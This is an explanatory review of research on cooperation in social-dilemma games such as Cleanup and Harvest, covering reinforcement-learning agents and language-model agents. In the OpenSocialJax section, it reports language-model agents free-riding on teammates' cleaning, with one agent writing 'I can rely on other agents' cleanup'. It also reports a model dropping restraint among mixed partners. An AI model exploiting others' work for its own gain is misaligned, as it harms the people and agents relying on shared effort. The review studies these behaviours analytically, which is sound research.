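In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of Cleanup played by artificial agents, alongside McKee and colleagues' experiment with people. The people organised the cleaning only when they could recognise one another and see who had contributed. The same 120 people played seven identifiable and seven anonymous episodes, so an inability to clean can't explain why they cleaned less when anonymous.

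The artificial agents trained on the game reward plus a reward for reputation:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0).

Here c is a fading count of the agent's own cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. α averaged about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so cleaning less than average brought a penalty about 15 times as large as cleaning more did. Hughes and colleagues trained two populations of 120 agents, for 100 million steps per agent. Agents in one population saw accurate counts for the players in view, while agents in the other saw counts with heavy noise added. The agents that saw accurate counts cleaned much more and had much higher returns.

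This control has two limitations. First, each population trained in only one condition, so the comparison is between agents with different learned weights, whereas the human experiment shows the same players changing their behavior. Second, the agents calculated the reputation reward from the same counts they observed, so the noise affected both the observations and the reward. An anonymous agent might have failed because it couldn't tell who was cleaning when it chose an action, or because its penalties in training were unreliable. A researcher could separate these explanations by adding noise only to the observations, then only to the counts used for the reward.

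Hughes and colleagues argue that the reputation reward mainly helps agents discover how to clean, because by the end of training it is small compared with the reward from apples. However, a penalty can be small because agents have learned to avoid it. Each cleaning action adds 1 to an agent's count, which fades by 3 per cent per step. An agent whose count is 1 below average loses about 2.7 on that step, which is more than an apple is worth. The penalty may therefore still be a strong incentive for agents that rarely incur it.

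Like the people, the identifiable agents took turns cleaning, although dividing the river into territories would also have worked. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the other players soon find fewer apples, so they can learn that it is time to clean. Five agents moving at random almost never keep to separate stretches of river, so they get little experience of what territories would achieve, and this early behaviour biases them towards turn-taking.

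### A hidden gift

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of information in a game with no conflict of interest. Their Manitokan task is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 when both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. It loses nothing by doing so, but an agent that finds the key can't tell whether someone left it there.

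Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, several designed for assigning credit within a group. All had memory, yet all earned the group reward less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with some of the algorithms still learned to open their own doors. The researchers then told agents trained with four of the algorithms whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this didn't help.

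Telling each agent which action it had just taken did help. A policy network outputs probabilities and the program draws an action from them, so the network doesn't automatically receive that action as input. With this input, an agent can remember that it dropped the key and connect this with the later reward. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method then earned the group reward much more often than random agents, but the more specialised methods still failed. Success with the basic method varied considerably between runs until Malenfant and Richards corrected the update for the way the group reward depends on the other agent's changing policy.

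Here, adding an observation raised a flat curve without any change to the rewards. The effect depended heavily on the algorithm, since several learners received the same observation and could not use it.

### Withdrawing the reward

If a social reward only helps agents find a cooperative policy, they should keep cooperating without it. To test this, a researcher can train agents with the social reward, then continue training on the game reward alone.

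Cooperation may persist because the agents' own rewards are enough to sustain it, because the agents have stopped exploring, or because their learning rate has become too low for their behaviour to change. Training a new selfish agent alongside the cooperators can help distinguish these explanations. If the new agent earns more by defecting, the others had an incentive to defect that they hadn't discovered.

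If cooperation decays gradually after the social reward is removed, the agents are probably learning that defection earns them more reward. They could still cooperate just after the removal, because their weights had not yet changed. They may lose the skill later, as further training changes those weights. To check, the researcher could restore the social reward and measure how long cooperation takes to return. If it returns much faster than the agents first learned it, much of the ability probably survived.

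Removing a reward doesn't change an agent's policy until the next update. If cooperation collapses before then, the researcher must also have removed one of the policy's inputs, such as the other players' running totals. A sharp fall after further training is harder to interpret. In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, apples need three cleaners, so the return can fall to zero when one of them stops, even though the other two are still cleaning.

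Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran a withdrawal experiment in three games in which each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. A separate planning agent learned to give two players extra rewards and punishments to raise their total payoff. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and trained the players for another 4,000. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

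| Game | Never any planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Each player had only one adjustable number, which set its probability of cooperating. The players had no skill to forget, so the decline in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma must reflect their incentives. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs that Baumann and colleagues used, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Players began by cooperating 25 per cent of the time, so without the planner they drifted towards defection. The planner raised their cooperation above 50 per cent, and after that their own payoffs kept them cooperating.

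In Chicken, the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in that game, so the 53.8 per cent may have been measured during a continuing decline.

Adding the same reward and then withdrawing it can therefore lead to opposite results in different games. Players needed the reward only temporarily in the Stag Hunt, but they continued to need it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We couldn't have told these cases apart before the planner was removed, because the curves for both games reached almost the same level with the planner.

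Such experiments are rare, and none in Cleanup or Harvest seems to have removed a social reward and then continued training on the game reward alone. The closest is *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), which tested agents without the social reward but didn't train them further. In each training episode, Baker drew a new rule for how agents shared their rewards. The agents had only unreliable information about the rule, so they had to judge one another by their behaviour. In the tests, each agent kept its own reward and knew that it would.

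In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents cooperated with one another, while selfish learners always defected. The cooperating agents also defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. With partners that respond this way, cooperation can be in an agent's own interest. In Baker's version, two cooperators get 2 each per round, a lone defector gets 4 and two defectors get nothing. Suppose the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. Over ten rounds, an agent earns 20 by always cooperating and 4 by always defecting.

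Baker reports that the method also found cooperative outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest. This shows that a trained network can cooperate with other agents in those games when its own reward doesn't include theirs. But we don't know whether the agents would have learned to defect with further training.

Willis and colleagues found that in their seven-player Harvest, an agent always got a higher payoff from a defecting policy, however many of the others cooperated. We would therefore expect restraint to decay in a full withdrawal experiment, as it did when their solo-trained agents continued learning in large selfish groups. In Cleanup, their selfish policies also cleaned the river, but they usually let it get dirtier than the cooperative policies did before they started. Removing the social reward in Cleanup might therefore make agents clean later rather than stop cleaning.

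### What each control would show

The next table compares six controls. Each middle column gives the result we would expect if the selfish learners lacked only the ingredient in its heading. Learners may lack more than one. The predictions for a missing incentive assume that cooperation isn't already an equilibrium of the original game.

| Control | Network capacity or input missing | Incentive missing | Signal or bias missing | Run in Cleanup or Harvest? |
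|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, selfish reward | Cooperation rises if size was the limit | No lasting rise; defection may come sooner | Little change, unless the larger network is easier to train | Apparently not; Leibo and colleagues used Gathering and Wolfpack |
| Longer selfish run | Stays low | Stays low or falls | May eventually rise | Partly: returns stayed near 0 after 300 million steps in *SocialJax* Cleanup, and fell from an early peak in the Harvest runs of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* |
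| Delayed shaping | Fails with or without the delay | Still works, if agents can learn from the late reward | Benefit shrinks or disappears | Yes, with inequity aversion in both games; the benefit disappeared |
| Potential-based version of the social reward | Fails | Cooperation doesn't last | Cooperation rises and lasts | Apparently not |
| Same information without the reward | Cooperation rises if an input was missing | Stays low | Stays low, unless the information also helps learning | Yes, for influence in both games; returns rose, but less than with the reward |
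| Shaping withdrawn, training continued | Agents never learn to cooperate in the first place | Cooperation decays | Cooperation persists | Apparently not; Baker removed reward sharing but didn't continue training |

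## Language models in the same games

The agents in the earlier experiments started from random weights, so all their behavior had to come from training in the game. A large language model has already learned from text that includes discussions of public goods, overfishing and taking turns. If it starts to cooperate after a new instruction or a few rounds of feedback, with its weights unchanged, it probably had the ability already, unless the instruction or feedback contained the solution. If it did have the ability, "the capacity was present" can be true in the stronger sense that the trained model could already cooperate but didn't.

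Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, show how much a model's test results can depend on the way it has to act. They gave seven copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, a text description of Cleanup and had each copy choose one move at a time. The model fired the cleaning beam in 95.8 per cent of its choices, even with no waste in view, but never turned to face the waste, and the group collected no apples.

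Mao and Perrault then had the model choose from a list of short tasks, such as cleaning a particular patch of waste, while a planning program worked out the moves. With the same weights, the group's total rose from 0 to about 77 apples in Harvest but stayed at 0 in Cleanup. Reinforcement learning on the group's total then raised it to about 93 in Cleanup and 98 in Harvest. The agents in Harvest had learned more restraint than the increase from 77 to 98 suggests, because the untrained group had stripped all six patches by about step 200, while the trained group kept two or three alive to the end.

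### Programs that play the game

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies as Python programs. All ten agents ran the same program, which could read the whole map and call ready-made pathfinding functions. In this version of Cleanup, each shot of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1. The model wrote a program, received its results from five episodes, and revised it, three times in all.

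In some runs, the model received only the average reward per agent. In others, it also received efficiency (total reward per step), equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. In both cases, its instructions were to maximise reward per agent. The table shows efficiency, averaged over three runs. A score of 2.75 means a total reward of 2,750 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Game and model | First program | Revised with reward only | Revised with reward and social measures |
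|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |

The social measures play a similar role to prosocial shaping, but they change the model's information instead of its payoffs. In Cleanup, they raised Gemini's score by 54 per cent and Claude's by 20 per cent, though for both models the ranges of scores with and without the measures overlapped.

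Gallego's explanation is that a model can't tell what to fix from a low average reward in Cleanup. Two cleaners may be too few to keep apples growing, while eight may lose more reward by cleaning than they gain from the extra apples, and the average could be the same in both cases. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much. The programs fit this explanation, since Gemini and Claude sent more agents to clean as waste built up when they were given the social measures. When given only the reward, they assigned fixed cleaners, and in one program only four of the ten agents could ever clean. In Gathering, the average reward already showed which changes helped, so the social measures added little.

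This comes close to premise 3, that the added term supplies only a signal or a bias. However, defining equality as "fairness" might also change the model's objective, and Gallego didn't test the measures one at a time. There was also no selfish baseline. When every agent runs the same program, the program with the highest average reward also has the highest collective return, so no agent can free-ride on the others.

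The models needed only about 20 episodes of feedback. Gallego also trained a conventional Q-learner for 1,000 episodes, with half its reward based on the group's average and a bonus for cleaning, and it finished at −0.16 in Cleanup. These counts don't establish a 50-fold difference in sample complexity, because they exclude the models' pretraining. The prompt also identifies Cleanup by name as a sequential social dilemma, so the models may have drawn on published descriptions of it, while the Q-learner had only eight hand-made features.

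### Automating the search for instructions

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, design this process. Working as a coding agent, Claude rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to the model that wrote the policies, and kept a change if the resulting policies scored higher. The score was efficiency in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others. The table gives the average results for ten-agent Cleanup.

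| Policy writer | Search target | Efficiency | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | none (original set-up) | 1.93 | −159 |
| Gemini | efficiency | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini | worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet | none (original set-up) | 0.86 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet | efficiency | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet | worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

When the target was efficiency, some agents cleaned permanently and lost reward overall. The coding agent added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs that targeted the worst-off agent and in none of the four that targeted efficiency. In three of the four runs that had one, the mechanism was a cleaning rota. For example, with ten agents and three cleaning at a time in 50-step shifts, each agent would clean for 150 of every 500 steps.

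Gallego describes this cooperation as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". The rota works because one program controls every agent. An agent free to run its own program could skip its cleaning shifts and keep picking apples. High scores therefore show that the models can write a cooperative plan, but not that self-interested agents would follow it.

They are also weak evidence of what the policy writer could have worked out unaided, because the coding agent put the rota's formula into the policy writer's instructions. The coding agent also had some help from its own instructions, which suggested hints about public goods and a function for assigning roles but didn't mention rotating the cleaning.

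When a weaker model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote the policies, the original set-up scored −10 because all ten agents fired the cleaning beam repeatedly and ate nothing. A search for efficiency raised the score to 0.87, while a search that targeted the worst-off agent raised it to 1.71. Gallego suggests that the fairness target led to more structured instructions, which the weaker model could follow. A social objective thus improved the group's total even without a conflict of interest between agents, although each result comes from a single run.

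### Agents that see only their own rewards

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) restored the conflict of interest. Its five agents are separate copies of a language model. Each sees its own surroundings and score, can't talk to the others, and gets points only for the apples it eats. The agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. Between trials they keep a record of the rules they have discovered and a short list of lessons they write. The models' weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from these records.

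The games also have hidden rules. To clean the river in OpenCleanup, an agent must pick up two basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs make a working tool, each for a different kind of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models under three sets of rules per game. The table ranks the models by average return per agent in OpenHarvest. For OpenCleanup, it shows how soon a team ate its first apple in trials 2 to 5, and how its total cleaning changed between trials 2 and 5.

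| Model | OpenHarvest return | OpenCleanup, step of first apple | OpenCleanup, total cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 47 | slight fall |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 74 | fell |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 179 | fell |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 94 | fell |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 188 | fell |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 153 | slight fall |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 257 | rose |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 75 | stayed high |

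Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns in both games. By the last trial of OpenHarvest, GPT-6-Sol's agents knew slightly more of the apple values than Claude's did (78 per cent against 76 per cent), but Claude's agents took far more of their apples at the most valuable stage. No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial.

In OpenCleanup, most models improved after the first trial, but several then began to free-ride. The agents' notes suggest why. After one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, and added, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." A teammate had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten nothing. Such notes may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, but they could well have influenced it, because the agents read them at every step of the next trial.

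The teams that cleaned less in later trials had already shown that they could clean more, but they may have lacked an incentive. To check the payoffs, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In OpenCleanup, an agent with four cooperative teammates earned more by being selfish, and in OpenHarvest selfish agents always earned more. But Guo and colleagues point out that agents seeing only their own apples may overlook how much those apples depend on cleaning, which would be a missing signal rather than a missing incentive. Showing each agent the group's total, while still telling it to maximise its own score, would help distinguish these explanations.

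Changing a model's partners gives clearer evidence about incentives. Guo and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four other models. In OpenHarvest, its agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others." Its return fell to the level of the other models. The model had shown more restraint among copies of itself, so it was able to hold back. In OpenCleanup, it kept cleaning even though its return was far lower than in an all-Claude team, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

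### A rising curve without growing cooperation

Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², to measure how widely agents shared the cleaning. Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. The number is 5 if five agents clear equal amounts and 1 if one agent clears everything. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, for which it rose.

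Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the small model's late mastery of the tool recipes, though the curve alone could also suggest that it was learning to cooperate while the others were learning to free-ride. In the first trial, Qwen3.5-4B teams didn't clear any waste until step 324 on average, compared with steps 21 to 70 for the other models. In later trials they cleared their first waste at about step 63. They also picked up tools about 21 times for each working tool they made, when two pick-ups are normally enough.

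The measure counts only successful cleaning. If one agent knows a working recipe and four are trying to clean with useless tools, the effective number is 1. If three of the four then find recipes and clean as much as the first, it rises to 4, although nobody has become more willing to help. A researcher could test this explanation by giving the agents the recipes at the start. If they then shared the cleaning widely from the first trial, they had previously lacked the recipes rather than a reason to cooperate.

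A drop in the number of effective cleaners can also be misleading, because agents may be dividing up the work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B had fewer effective cleaners in later trials, but their total cleaning stayed high and their returns held steady or rose.

### New reasoning or easier sampling

Researchers disagree about a similar inference outside these games. Many developers train language models on math and programming problems using reinforcement learning and a program that checks each answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training gives models new reasoning ability or makes existing ability easier to sample. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving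 it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 per cent to 50. Yue and colleagues found that, on all their benchmarks, trained models did better than the original models with one attempt but worse with many. They concluded that training mainly made the models more likely to sample correct solutions they could already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic, where training changed the models' outputs but not their internal representations of errors.

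Others reply that the crossing doesn't rule out new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. The average didn't show these gains because the model got worse at other problems. When they trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. But 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time.

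Pass@k can also credit right answers reached by wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that the trained models' advantage holds at every k when the reasoning must be correct too. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved.

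The effect of training may depend on how often a model already succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training is safest when correct answers are already fairly common, and that it can eliminate solutions that rarely appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that there is no reward to learn from if no attempt succeeds.

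Mao and Perrault saw an extreme case in Cleanup when they trained the model on single moves, without the menu. It fired the cleaning beam even more often, in 98.4 per cent of its choices. The model could have turned towards the river first, but it almost never did, so training had no success to reinforce.
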